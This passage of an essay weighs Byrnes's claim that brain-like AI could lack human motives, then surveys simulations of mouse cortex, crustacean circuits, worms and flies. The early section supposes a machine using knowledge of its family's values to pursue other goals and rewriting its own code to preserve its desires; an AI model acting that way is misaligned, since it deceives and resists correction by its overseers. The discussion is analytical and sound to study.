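Children learn language and much else from other people, and they seem to want company from the start, so a machine without social drives might never become very intelligent. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks a machine may need an innate tendency to attend to people and speech. But attending to people doesn't require caring about them, and he doubts that any of the drives behind sympathy or guilt are essential.

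Byrnes's main evidence is weaker than he suggests. The sociopaths he describes still had some social instincts, and he notes that they were more interested in manipulating people than toys. People with ordinary social emotions also raised and taught them. These cases show that someone with unusual social drives can be very capable. They don't show that someone with none could become capable, or that a society of such people could have developed language and science. A machine wouldn't have to repeat that history, though, because it could learn from what people have written. The objection is a reason to expect builders to include more human-like drives than Byrnes predicts, at least early in training, but it doesn't give them a reason to include the full set.

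### Upbringing and human data

Byrnes argues that raising the machine in a loving family, as many people suggest, may not give it human motives. He says people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, often with severe injuries such as the loss of a limb. Children's responses to kindness and discipline are partly inherited. Without them, a machine might learn exactly what its family valued and use that knowledge to pursue other goals. Byrnes also expects a brain-like machine to keep learning after it leaves home, so habits that depended on its parents' supervision might not last.

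Byrnes thinks upbringing matters too. People from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect in childhood can do terrible harm. A machine might also act on its early desires in ways it couldn't reverse, or change its own code to preserve them. He proposes combining suitable social drives with suitable experience, and thinks a loving family would probably provide that experience. Learning our culture could plausibly teach a machine the content of many human values, such as what counts as rude, and a critic might say this is enough because most human values are cultural ideas. But the sociopaths Byrnes discusses learned the same culture and were not moved by it, which suggests that it's possible to know a value without caring about it.

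Training on human data is a more serious challenge, because language models can produce human-sounding preferences without a hypothalamus. Byrnes thinks they are a different case because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation learning, in which a system observes what people write and directly produces the same kind of thing. Human children don't learn this way, since a child who copies an adult usually has a reason to want to. Byrnes accepts that imitation may help language models follow instructions sensibly, but thinks it also prevents them from working things out far beyond what people already know. He therefore expects builders to turn eventually to brain-like systems that learn from rewards, which would not get human motives by imitation.

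His view of language models' limits looks too pessimistic now that they prove new theorems. If imitation can lead to that much ability, builders have less reason to switch to the kind of machine he fears. They could also train a brain-like system to imitate people before letting it learn from its own rewards. It would then start with human-like behaviour, and how much survived would depend on how strongly the later rewards reinforced it.

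## Circuit simulations run with and without biological detail

Byrnes's argument is about which parts of the brain a builder includes. To find out how much the fine detail inside a part matters, researchers can build the same circuit twice, with the same wiring and input but different kinds of model neuron. This is close to a fair test of the claim, but so far researchers have done it only for pieces of nervous system far too small to have a mind.

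### The same patch of cortex built twice

The most thorough comparisons come from the Allen Institute, which has modelled the area of a mouse's cortex that first receives signals from the eyes. Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues (2018), in *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico*, simulated 45,000 neurons, over half the cells in the layer where those signals arrive. The 10,000 neurons in the middle were modelled in detail, each with a realistic branching shape divided into roughly 100 to 200 compartments, and ten sets of ion channels in the cell body. The 35,000 around them were point neurons, included to stop the edge of the patch from distorting activity in the middle.

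The team adjusted the strengths of the connections using only two half-second trials, one with a grey screen and one with moving stripes. Without adjusting the model further, they ran about 3,600 simulations with stimuli that included photographs, film clips, flashes and moving bars, and compared the results with recordings from live mice. Much of the simulated activity matched the recordings. The excitatory neurons preferred stripes at particular angles about as strongly as real ones do, a minority of cells fired far more than the rest, and the patch as a whole produced a rhythm of about 20 cycles a second.

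The detailed model poorly reproduced the neurons' preference for one direction of motion. Real neurons in this layer respond more to stripes moving one way than the other and score about 0.4 to 0.5 on an index of this preference, while the simulated neurons scored close to zero. Arkhipov and colleagues attribute the gap to their crude model of the input to the cortex, which included brief responses to a stimulus but no sustained ones. If they are right, more detail inside the cortical neurons would not have helped, because the model lacked the sustained input.

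They then replaced all the detailed neurons with leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons. They kept the connections and the input the same but readjusted the connection strengths by the same procedure. In one version a spike affected the next cell instantly, and in the other its effect faded over time, as it does at a real synapse.

| Measure | Live mice | Detailed neurons | Point neurons, instant synapses | Point neurons, fading synapses |
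|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for stripes at one angle | 0.4–0.5 | 0.4–0.5 | Higher | Close to the detailed model |
| Rhythm of the whole patch | Strong peak near 20 cycles a second | About 20 cycles a second | Largely absent | 10–20 cycles a second |
| Share of a cell's excitatory input that comes from outside the cortex | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

Average firing rates were also similar in all the versions, though at least three quarters of the point neurons never fired without a stimulus, compared with half or fewer of the detailed ones. Giving the synapses a realistic time course brought back most of the rhythm, which suggests that a builder could get brain rhythms without simulating cell membranes. But the same change made the result in the last row of the table less realistic. Other cortical cells supply nearly two thirds of a neuron's excitatory input in a live mouse, but they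 supplied only a third in the version with this change.

Changing the wiring had a bigger effect than simplifying the neurons. In the standard model, excitatory cells that prefer similar angles are more likely to connect and have stronger connections. When the team randomised both the connections and their strengths, the preference for particular angles almost disappeared. When they randomised only which cells connected and kept the rule about strengths, most of the preference remained. The point-neuron versions behaved in much the same way. What these neurons respond to therefore depends heavily on the pattern of connection strengths and much less on what is inside each cell. This is good evidence for the view that a point-neuron model is enough, at least for this one ability.

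The comparison may even understate how well point neurons can perform. Arkhipov and colleagues say that a different way of adjusting the connection strengths might have removed some of the remaining mismatches. But their detailed model was also simple. Its dendrites had no active ion channels, its synapses never changed with use, it had no neuromodulators, and it represented the rest of the brain only as background activity that was either on or off. Both versions lacked these features, so comparing them would not show whether the features matter.

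Billeh, Gratiy and colleagues (2018), in *Building and simulating a biophysically detailed network model*, described a larger successor with about 230,000 neurons from every layer of the same area, about 51,000 of them detailed. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, each neuron in the detailed version has a counterpart in the point-neuron version with the same position and connections. The point neurons were also a richer type than the ones in the 2018 comparison. *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, a paper on the software, describes a test in which the team ran both versions on stripes moving in eight directions, ten times each, and compared their firing rates and direction preferences with recordings from mice. Billeh and colleagues' 2020 paper on the finished models reported that the two versions had similar distributions of firing rates.

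### How much one neuron does

Arkhipov and colleagues thought point neurons would probably miss some of what happens in dendrites. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure how complicated a single neuron is, including its dendrites. They took an existing detailed model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, gave it random patterns of input spikes, and recorded when it fired. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether it would fire. If only a large network can do this, the neuron's computation is probably complicated.

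A network with a single hidden unit was enough to mimic an integrate-and-fire point neuron, but the detailed neuron required seven layers, each 128 units wide. Given one millisecond when the neuron fired and another when it didn't, this larger network assigns a higher spike probability to the first about 99% of the time. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the necessary depth as five to eight layers.

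Most of this complexity came from one kind of receptor. When a spike reaches an excitatory synapse, the transmitter opens two main types of receptor on the receiving cell. AMPA receptors open whenever the transmitter arrives. NMDA receptors pass much current only if the voltage across the surrounding membrane is already raised, so their effect depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the detailed neuron, a network with only one hidden layer predicted its spikes just as well. A single hidden unit still wasn't enough, so the neuron's other features also added some complexity.

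They also studied one branch of a mouse neuron with nine synapses. A network with four hidden units could imitate the branch, and one of those units responded best when the inputs arrived in order from the far end of the branch towards the cell body. A point neuron with nine equally strong synapses responds the same way whatever order they fire in.

These results show that a point neuron leaves out a lot of what a cortical neuron can do, but not that the brain uses all of it. Beniaguev and colleagues gave their neuron random input, and they suggest that future work test whether a single neuron could learn a useful task such as recognising handwritten digits. They also say that seven layers is an upper limit, because a smaller network they didn't find might do equally well. Their network imitated a model of a neuron, so it also lacked anything the model left out, such as the effects of neuromodulators.

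The same work offers builders a way around the problem. The imitating network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model because it did not have to solve thousands of equations for the currents in each branch. A rule that needs much less computation replaced most of the biophysics with little loss of accuracy, whereas Cao and Chirimuuta argued that a substitute for the brain's biology would probably need enormous resources. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* takes a similar approach. Under input like that of a working brain, its network reproduced how a neuron's firing rate changes with the proportion of NMDA receptors at its synapses.

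Human neurons may be harder to approximate with simpler models. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of every depth tested predicted a human neuron's behavior less accurately than that of a rat neuron of the same type. The human cell has larger and more complex dendrites, and its NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. A level of detail that is good enough for simulating a rat brain might therefore leave out more of what matters in a human one.

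### Many circuits with one rhythm

A small cluster of neurons in a lobster's stomach produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order about every one and a half seconds. Researchers know how these cells connect and what the rhythm should look like, so they can easily check whether a model produces it. A model of a patch of cortex is harder to check because it's hard to say when cortex is working properly.

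Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used this circuit to find out how precisely its properties must be set. They reduced it to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, and each neuron came in five or six versions with different amounts of the various ion channels. They simulated all 20,250,000 (5⁶ × 6⁴) possible circuits.

About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared their rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst. On all 15 measures, 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the normal range. These circuits were very different from one another. They included all 150 combinations of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength tested, including zero. The seventh almost always had to be weak, as it is in the real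 animal.

In real animals, too, the amount of a given ion channel in the same identified neuron can differ severalfold from one animal to another. So a builder does not have to copy the exact values from any one brain, and small errors in measuring them may not matter. But nearly 98% of the simulated circuits failed to produce the rhythm, so the values have to suit one another, even though different combinations can work. Because all of the circuits had ion channels, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a builder leaves the channels out.

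### Alike at rest, different in the heat

Circuits that produce the same rhythm by different means might behave differently when conditions change. Researchers have tested this by warming the stomach circuits of crabs. The crab *Cancer borealis* lives in water that can vary between 8 and 24°C in a day, so its neurons have to work across that range. In *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015) explain that the pyloric rhythm normally speeds up as the water warms, but each neuron keeps its place in the cycle. At more extreme temperatures the rhythm breaks down, which they call a crash.

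Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the neurons that set the pace and warmed them from 7 to 31°C. At moderate temperatures the neurons behaved much as they do in the intact circuit. Above 23°C the rhythm kept speeding up in some animals, slowed in others, and in many stopped, apparently in two distinct ways. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* describes similar variety in the shore crab, whose neurons at 35°C could fire irregular bursts, fire continuously or fall silent, depending on the animal. The rhythm returned when the researchers cooled the circuit.

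According to *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms*, the usual explanation is that animals differ in how much of each ion channel their neurons have. Heat affects each type of channel differently, so two circuits that balance their currents in different ways can behave alike at 11°C and differently at 27°C. Computer models support this explanation. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) built several models that keep the rhythm over a range of temperatures, and found that the currents mainly responsible for it can change gradually as the temperature rises. Removing one current can therefore have different effects at different temperatures, even in a circuit whose rhythm looks normal across the whole range.

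Some faults appear only while conditions are changing. In *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response*, researchers used caesium to block one current in crab neurons. Normally the neurons' rhythm speeds up as the temperature rises. With the current blocked, it tended to slow down while the temperature was rising and speed up again once the temperature was steady. Someone who measured only at steady temperatures could easily have missed this.

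*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* compares the importance of ion channels and synapses. The researchers made 100 models of the pyloric circuit, all with normal rhythms, and randomly changed either the 27 ion channel values or the seven synapse values. Some models tolerated much larger changes than others, but in all 100, changes to the ion channels disrupted the rhythm more easily than changes to the synapses. This is a problem for anyone hoping to rely on a connectome, which records synapses but very little about channels.

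The result seems to conflict with the Allen Institute's finding that connection strengths matter most, perhaps because the two circuits do different jobs. A stomach neuron must burst at the right moment, and its own channels largely determine when it can. Neurons in the visual cortex mostly respond to input from other cells. The researchers also note that all the synapses in their model of the stomach circuit are inhibitory, and that synapses might matter more in circuits dominated by excitation. They want someone to repeat the study on a model of cortex.

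Neuromodulators help keep the crab's rhythms going. *Neuromodulation to the Rescue* describes another stomach rhythm, which drives the crab's internal teeth. A rise of only 3°C stopped it because one neuron began to leak too much current. The researchers could restart it by cancelling the leak electronically, increasing the input from a neuron that releases neuromodulators, or adding one of the chemicals it releases. A model without neuromodulators could reproduce the rhythm perfectly at the lower temperature but have no way to restore it at the higher one.

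These chemicals may also make animals more alike. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that when researchers cut off the supply of neuromodulators to the pyloric circuit, the timing of its neurons varied more from crab to crab. Adding neuromodulators called neuropeptides usually reduced the variation again. If human brains work in a similar way, some of what people have in common may depend on chemistry that most brain models leave out. But nobody has shown this, and inferring it from a crab's stomach circuit is a big step.

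A model that behaves like an animal in normal conditions may therefore behave quite differently in the heat, in a fever or under the influence of a drug. But ordinary crabs also differ in the heat, and some lose their rhythm a few degrees before others. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a model that loses its rhythm differently from the animal it copies fails as an individual emulation but may still be good enough as a species-generic one. To support the claim about alien minds, a simplified circuit would have to respond in ways that no healthy member of the species does. The heating experiments don't test that, because every animal and model in them had ion channels.

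### A point neuron that misses a change

A single point neuron is enough to show how a model can fit the data well and still fail later. In the leaky integrate-and-fire equation given earlier, a steady input makes the voltage rise from its resting level towards a limit of RI. After a time t it has risen by RI(1 − e^(−t/τ)). Setting this rise equal to the threshold θ and solving for t gives the time T between spikes:

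T = τ ln(RI / (RI − θ))

If τ is 20 milliseconds, θ is 15 millivolts and RI is 20 millivolts, then T is 20 × ln 4, or 27.7 milliseconds, and the neuron fires about 36 times a second.

Suppose the real neuron also has a slow current that opposes the input and lowers RI by 4 millivolts. The limit falls to 16 millivolts, T becomes 20 × ln 16, or 55.5 milliseconds, and the neuron fires about 18 times a second. Losing one fifth of the drive halves the firing rate, because the voltage now only just reaches the threshold.

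Suppose a modeller who doesn't know about the slow current records 18 spikes a second from this neuron. The modeller can match that rate by leaving RI at 20 millivolts and raising the model's threshold to 18.75 millivolts. The model is then also fairly accurate for an input it wasn't fitted to. If the input rises to 25 millivolts, the real neuron fires about 40 times a second and the model about 36, an error of about a tenth.

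Then a neuromodulator blocks the slow current. With the original input, the real neuron goes from 18 spikes a second to 36. The model has no slow current to block, so it stays at 18. Its error is now 50%, which the modeller could not have predicted from the earlier recordings. Real neuromodulators change neurons' own currents in this way, sometimes enough to make a silent neuron fire in bursts.

The model passed a test with a new input but failed when the neuron itself changed. The network that imitated a cortical neuron has passed only the first, easier kind of test. According to the journal version of the study, it performed well on input very unlike its training data, but the neuron it imitated always had the same properties.

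Like the chip that lacked a sensor, the point neuron is easy to repair. It needs one extra term for the slow current and a number for the level of the neuromodulator. Discovering that the current exists is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers often can't determine a model's settings from recordings of ordinary brain activity, and they want more experiments that deliberately disturb the circuit and measure its response.

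### Larger simulations

Researchers have also simulated much larger networks, but usually with less detail in each neuron. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* describes a patch five millimetres square with 108,150 neurons and about 155 million synapses. The model includes only about a tenth of the neurons in the real patch, to make the simulation feasible. Zanichelli and colleagues say that feasibility studies on large clusters of graphics chips have approached the scale of the human brain, but with simplified neurons. They say that the main limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and how fast chips can exchange data, and that most models still leave out neuromodulators.

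No detailed simulation of a whole human brain exists to compare with a simple one, and running a detailed one for long would be very slow with the methods of the 2018 mouse study. Arkhipov and colleagues needed about an hour on 120 processor cores to simulate one second of activity in a small patch of mouse brain, so simulating a single day would take almost ten years. Newer hardware and networks that imitate detailed models should reduce this time a great deal, but a human-like mind might also need years of simulated upbringing.

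The existing comparisons do give some evidence about the first of the four outcomes, in which a simplified system doesn't work at all. The point-neuron versions of the mouse cortex worked, in that their activity didn't die away or turn into a seizure, although the team had chosen the connection strengths partly to prevent that.

These comparisons can't help us choose between the other three outcomes, because a simulated patch of cortex has no personality or desires, doesn't talk to anyone, and can't make the kind of mistake a person makes. Of the five measures, the comparisons bear only on inner workings, and we don't know how differences there would affect the rest. In one of the point-neuron versions, for example, two thirds of a cell's excitatory input came from outside the cortex, when the true figure is about one third. A mouse with a cortex like that might see normally, see badly, or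 see in a way no mouse ever has. The simulations also lasted a few seconds at most and their synapses never changed, so they could not show any effect on learning or temperament. To find out whether the missing detail changes what an animal does, researchers have to connect the simulated neurons to a body, which for now means choosing an animal with a very small nervous system.

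## Simulated worms and flies

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections for decades. An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000, and the first complete map of their connections appeared in 2024. Worms and flies are the only animals whose whole nervous systems researchers have modelled from complete wiring, so they offer the best test we have of how well wiring alone predicts what an animal's neurons, and eventually its body, will do.

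### The worm's signals and its wiring

If wiring were enough, someone with the worm's connectome could predict which neurons would respond when a given neuron became active. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested this in living worms. They engineered worms whose neurons become active when hit by light of a certain colour, and glow when active. They held each worm still and stimulated a different neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes, while recording the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310 of them.

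The wiring predicted some of these responses. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart. But many directly connected pairs showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly to others that had almost no route to them in the wiring map.

Signals can take indirect routes, so it would be unfair to compare the responses only with the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, taking the strengths of the connections from the connectome and using gene activity to estimate which ones excite and which inhibit. The simulation's R² was below 0, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. A perfect prediction would score 1. The researchers then used a computer to find the best strength and sign for every connection, without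 adding any that the map lacked. The agreement improved but was still poor, which suggests that wrong strengths were not the only problem.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. When the team repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts this kind of release, the wiring predicted their signals somewhat better. For example, the neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the wiring predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. But all three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID releases. They responded strongly in normal worms, and in the mutants their responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides,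 some of them in less than a second.

These signals count as fine detail here, and they act too quickly to model as a slow change in the worm's mood. But a modeller can include their effects without simulating any chemistry. Randi and colleagues built a second simulation from the responses they had measured, with a rule for how activity in each neuron changes activity in another. It contained no neuropeptides or receptors, and it predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the connectome simulation did. Some connections may work only when a worm is hungry, for example, so rules measured in one state might fail in another.

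The mismatch may also be smaller than it looks. The connectome simulation relied on assumptions about timing that could be wrong, and the engineered worms were so unhealthy that they crawled at less than a fifth of normal speed. Neuropeptides don't explain all of the mismatch, since the wiring still predicted the mutants' signals poorly. Neuropeptides might matter less in a large brain, where they have further to drift.

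The worm is hard to model despite its small size. Asimov Press reports that the best recordings capture about half of a worm's neurons when it is held still, and less than a third when it can move, because its head swings too fast for current methods to follow. Modellers have had more success with parts of the worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of the core neurons that control crawling. It compares the simulation's responses with the map that Randi and colleagues measured, and reports that the simulated neurons, left alone, settle into a state that favours crawling forwards. A convincing model of the whole worm is missing partly because the data are incomplete, so its absence is weak evidence that such a model would need every molecule.

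### How far a connectome fixes activity

A two-neuron circuit shows why two networks with the same connectome can behave differently. Both neurons receive the same steady input I and inhibit each other through ten synapses in each direction. Each neuron's activity settles at I minus w times the other's activity, or at zero if that would be negative, where w is the number of synapses multiplied by the strength of one synapse.

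If each synapse has a strength of 0.05, w is 0.5, and both neurons settle at I/(1 + w), or two thirds of I. If each synapse has a strength of 0.2, w is 2, and the balance between the neurons is unstable. Whichever neuron is slightly more active silences the other and settles at I. Both neurons respond to the input in the first circuit, and the second works as a switch, but their synapse maps would be identical.

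A wiring diagram can still rule out some computations. Ramaswamy and Banerjee (2014), in *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons*, studied networks in which signals never loop back and asked which computations such a network could not perform, whatever the properties of its neurons. For some arrangements the wiring alone may exclude certain computations, but for others they concluded that one probably needs to know more about the neurons.

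Testing each neuron separately would not provide all of that missing knowledge. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) explains that neurons with very different internal properties can behave alike in isolation but respond differently to the same disturbance, much as the crabs' stomach circuits did when researchers warmed them.

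Other theoretical work is more encouraging for a builder who wants to leave detail out. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2024), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how many independent patterns of activity a network produces. In their model networks, this depends only on how much the strengths of the connections vary and how many dominant patterns the connections contain. This is a kind of scale separation, since two summary numbers replace an enormous list of connection strengths. But they also found that the structure of the connections can dramatically change what a network does as a whole without leaving any trace in the activity of single neurons, so someone who checks a simulation one neuron at a time could miss the change.

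Researchers can also draw very different conclusions from the same map. Some analyses of the fly connectome find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* models the same brain as a system of equations and finds small groups of neurons that hardly affect one another. According to the paper, someone will have to stimulate the neurons to find out.

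### A fly brain with identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, found that a very simple model worked surprisingly well. They simulated about 127,400 neurons from an adult fly's brain as leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons, all with the same resting voltage, threshold and timing. Each connection's strength was its number of synapses multiplied by one constant, and was positive or negative depending on the transmitter the sending neuron probably releases. They took the other values from earlier research, so this constant was the only number they had to adjust.

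When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. The team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked at MN9, a motor neuron that helps to lift the proboscis. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, keeping the network's size and mix of strengths the same, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100. The response therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring.

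The team then used the model to make predictions about real flies, in which they could switch particular neurons on or off with light.

| Prediction from the model | Result in real flies |
|---|---|
| Switching on any of 11 cell types, out of 106, will lift the proboscis | 10 of the 11 lifted it, and so did 4 of the other 95 |
| Silencing any of six neurons will weaken the response to water | Five of the six did |
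| A group of taste neurons that researchers had linked to attraction will suppress the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar | Correct on both counts |
| One group of touch neurons on the antennae will barely activate a key grooming neuron, despite direct connections to it | Correct |

Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. This figure overstates the model's accuracy a little, because most of the 106 cell types in the first row have no effect on the proboscis. Predicting that none of them would lift it would have been right about 87% of the time. Without those tests, Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84%, which is still impressive for a model whose neurons are all the same.

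Most of the errors were of two kinds. No neuron in the model fires until something stimulates it, so the model can't show what happens when one neuron inhibits another that is normally active. The model was also wrong about Usnea, a cell type that strongly affects feeding in real flies. The team suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, and when they disabled a gene that those cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells were silent. Some of the failures in both the worm and fly models involve this kind of missing chemistry.

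The model also has no hunger. The same researchers had previously found that hunger in real flies acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the cells they connect to. Without some stand-in for that effect, the simulated fly reacts to sugar the same way however much it has eaten. Leaving hunger out preserves an ability but removes part of a motive, which is the pattern that the claim about alien minds depends on. However, a fly that never feels full seems more impaired than alien.

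The test also covered very little of what a fly does. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the model's neurons, and the simulated fly could not learn, court a mate or fly. Flies may also be unusually easy to model from their wiring. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what a circuit does, whereas learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex.

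### Finding the missing numbers by training

Shiu's team gave every neuron the same properties because nobody had measured the real ones. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead tried to infer these properties from the circuit's function. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects movement. They took the connections and the number of synapses in each from the connectome. That left 734 unknown numbers for how fast each type of cell responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types.

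The team showed the network video clips and had a computer adjust the 734 numbers until the network was good at estimating how things in the clips were moving. They used no recordings of neural activity. After training 50 versions from scratch, they compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light getting brighter or to light getting dimmer, and the typical prediction from these ten versions was correct for all 32. The versions also correctly predicted that two well-known groups of cells, T4 and T5, respond to movement in a particular direction.

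Neither the wiring nor the training was enough alone. A network with the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers predicted the preferences for brighter or dimmer light well, but did poorly on direction. Trained networks also did poorly when the team gave them only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells. So for this circuit, a builder could skip measuring the ion channels if they had accurate wiring and knew what the circuit was supposed to do.

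That second condition is much harder to meet for a human brain. Training on a task can recover only the details that affect performance on it. If a builder trained a simulated human brain to hold conversations, the training would not push its unknown numbers towards the values that make a person restless when alone, unless that restlessness showed up in the conversations.

Researchers can also overestimate what the real wiring contributes. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, compared the same visual network with randomly wired ones. After five steps of training, the network with the fly's wiring had an error of 0.51 and the random one 0.70. But both had started from values already fitted to the fly's wiring. When both started from the same random values, the advantage vanished. The fly's network still had slightly lower activity than the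 random one, but this difference also disappeared when Dhiman compared it with a network in which every neuron kept its original number of inputs and outputs.

Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten steps, so the comparison doesn't show how they would differ after full training. It also doesn't contradict Lappalainen and colleagues, who asked whether the network's cells behave like a fly's cells. Networks with several kinds of wiring might learn to detect movement equally well, and only one of them might do it as a fly does.

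### Giving the simulated fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, a repost of the announcement, attributes these behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The company's later technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The system repeats four steps:

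1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the antennae, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. Shiu's model of the brain runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. A program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and converts it into commands such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers, which engineers had already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The fly's new position then changes what its senses detect.

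A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon Systems' engineers hand-picked the few they used and chose how strongly each one would affect, for example, turning speed. The simulated fly also had a visual system, but the company describes its activity as "decorative" because it hardly influenced what the fly did.

The company compares its method to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. This is reasonable for finding out when the brain model would send the fly left or make it eat. But the leg movements, the most lifelike part of the video, came from the controllers, so they are not evidence about the brain model. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, said in The Transmitter's article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was fair to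 say the system was not a full copy of a fly.

One obstacle was that the 2024 map covered only the brain. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, made with the Janelia Research Campus and other partners. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that drive the legs and wings. In principle, a modeller could now trace a signal from the eye to the muscles without guessing the wiring beyond the brain.

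Members of the public started using the map within days. 虎嗅网's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) describes a graduate student's demonstration in Minecraft two days after the release, and notes that such projects combine the fly's wiring with rules that people designed. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) covers two other projects. In one, a developer fed frames from the game Doom to the simulated fly's sensory neurons and stimulated two dopamine cells whenever the player took damage, to see if the simulated fly would learn. In the other, the simulated fly controlled Super Mario and repeatedly walked him into walls.

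Mineault examined these projects and concluded that most of those whose code he could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement, in which what the fly senses drives its brain, its brain drives its body, and the movement changes what it senses next. The maker of a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had trained on a single song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. Other people had trained a very flexible program on top of the connectome, or had adjusted the connectome itself during training. Mineault objects that such a program could learn the game with almost any network underneath it, so its success depends little on the fly's connectome.

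Some attempts come closer. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobbyist's machine in which a webcam stimulates the simulated fly's visual neurons and the activity of its leg neurons drives a small walking robot. Sensors on the robot send signals about its movements back to the neurons that a fly uses to balance and to sense where its legs are. This forms a loop between the simulated neurons and the robot, but the hobbyist still had to invent a rule that turns the activity of many leg neurons into the speed of two motors.

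Researchers at Janelia have since tried to replace invented rules of this kind with anatomy. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model they presented at a conference in November. They linked each of a virtual fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and did the same for thousands of bristles and other sensors that send signals to the brain. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons while it walked forwards made it turn. The team used machine learning to build the model, but they compared its internal activity with that of a real fly, which makes the result more convincing than a video of walking.

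### The digital sphinx

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues have shown that a video of walking can prove little. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they used a worm's nervous system to control a fly's body. Worms have no legs and crawl by bending from side to side, so nothing in the worm's wiring evolved for walking.

The virtual fly's body sent sensory information to a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The team trained this interface by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and strengthens those that earn a reward, in this case for moving the legs as a real fly does. The connections between the worm's neurons stayed fixed during training. By the end, the fly walked realistically.

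A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the activity of two of the worm's neurons rises and falls, one as sin t and the other as cos t. An interface can combine them to make the same rhythm shifted by any amount φ, because sin(t + φ) = cos φ × sin t + sin φ × cos t. When flies walk, three of their legs typically swing together while the other three are on the ground. The interface can send sin t (φ = 0) to the first three legs and −sin t (φ = 180°) to the other three. It needs only two numbers for each leg, cos φ and sin φ, and a clock could supply the rhythm just as well as the worm's neurons.

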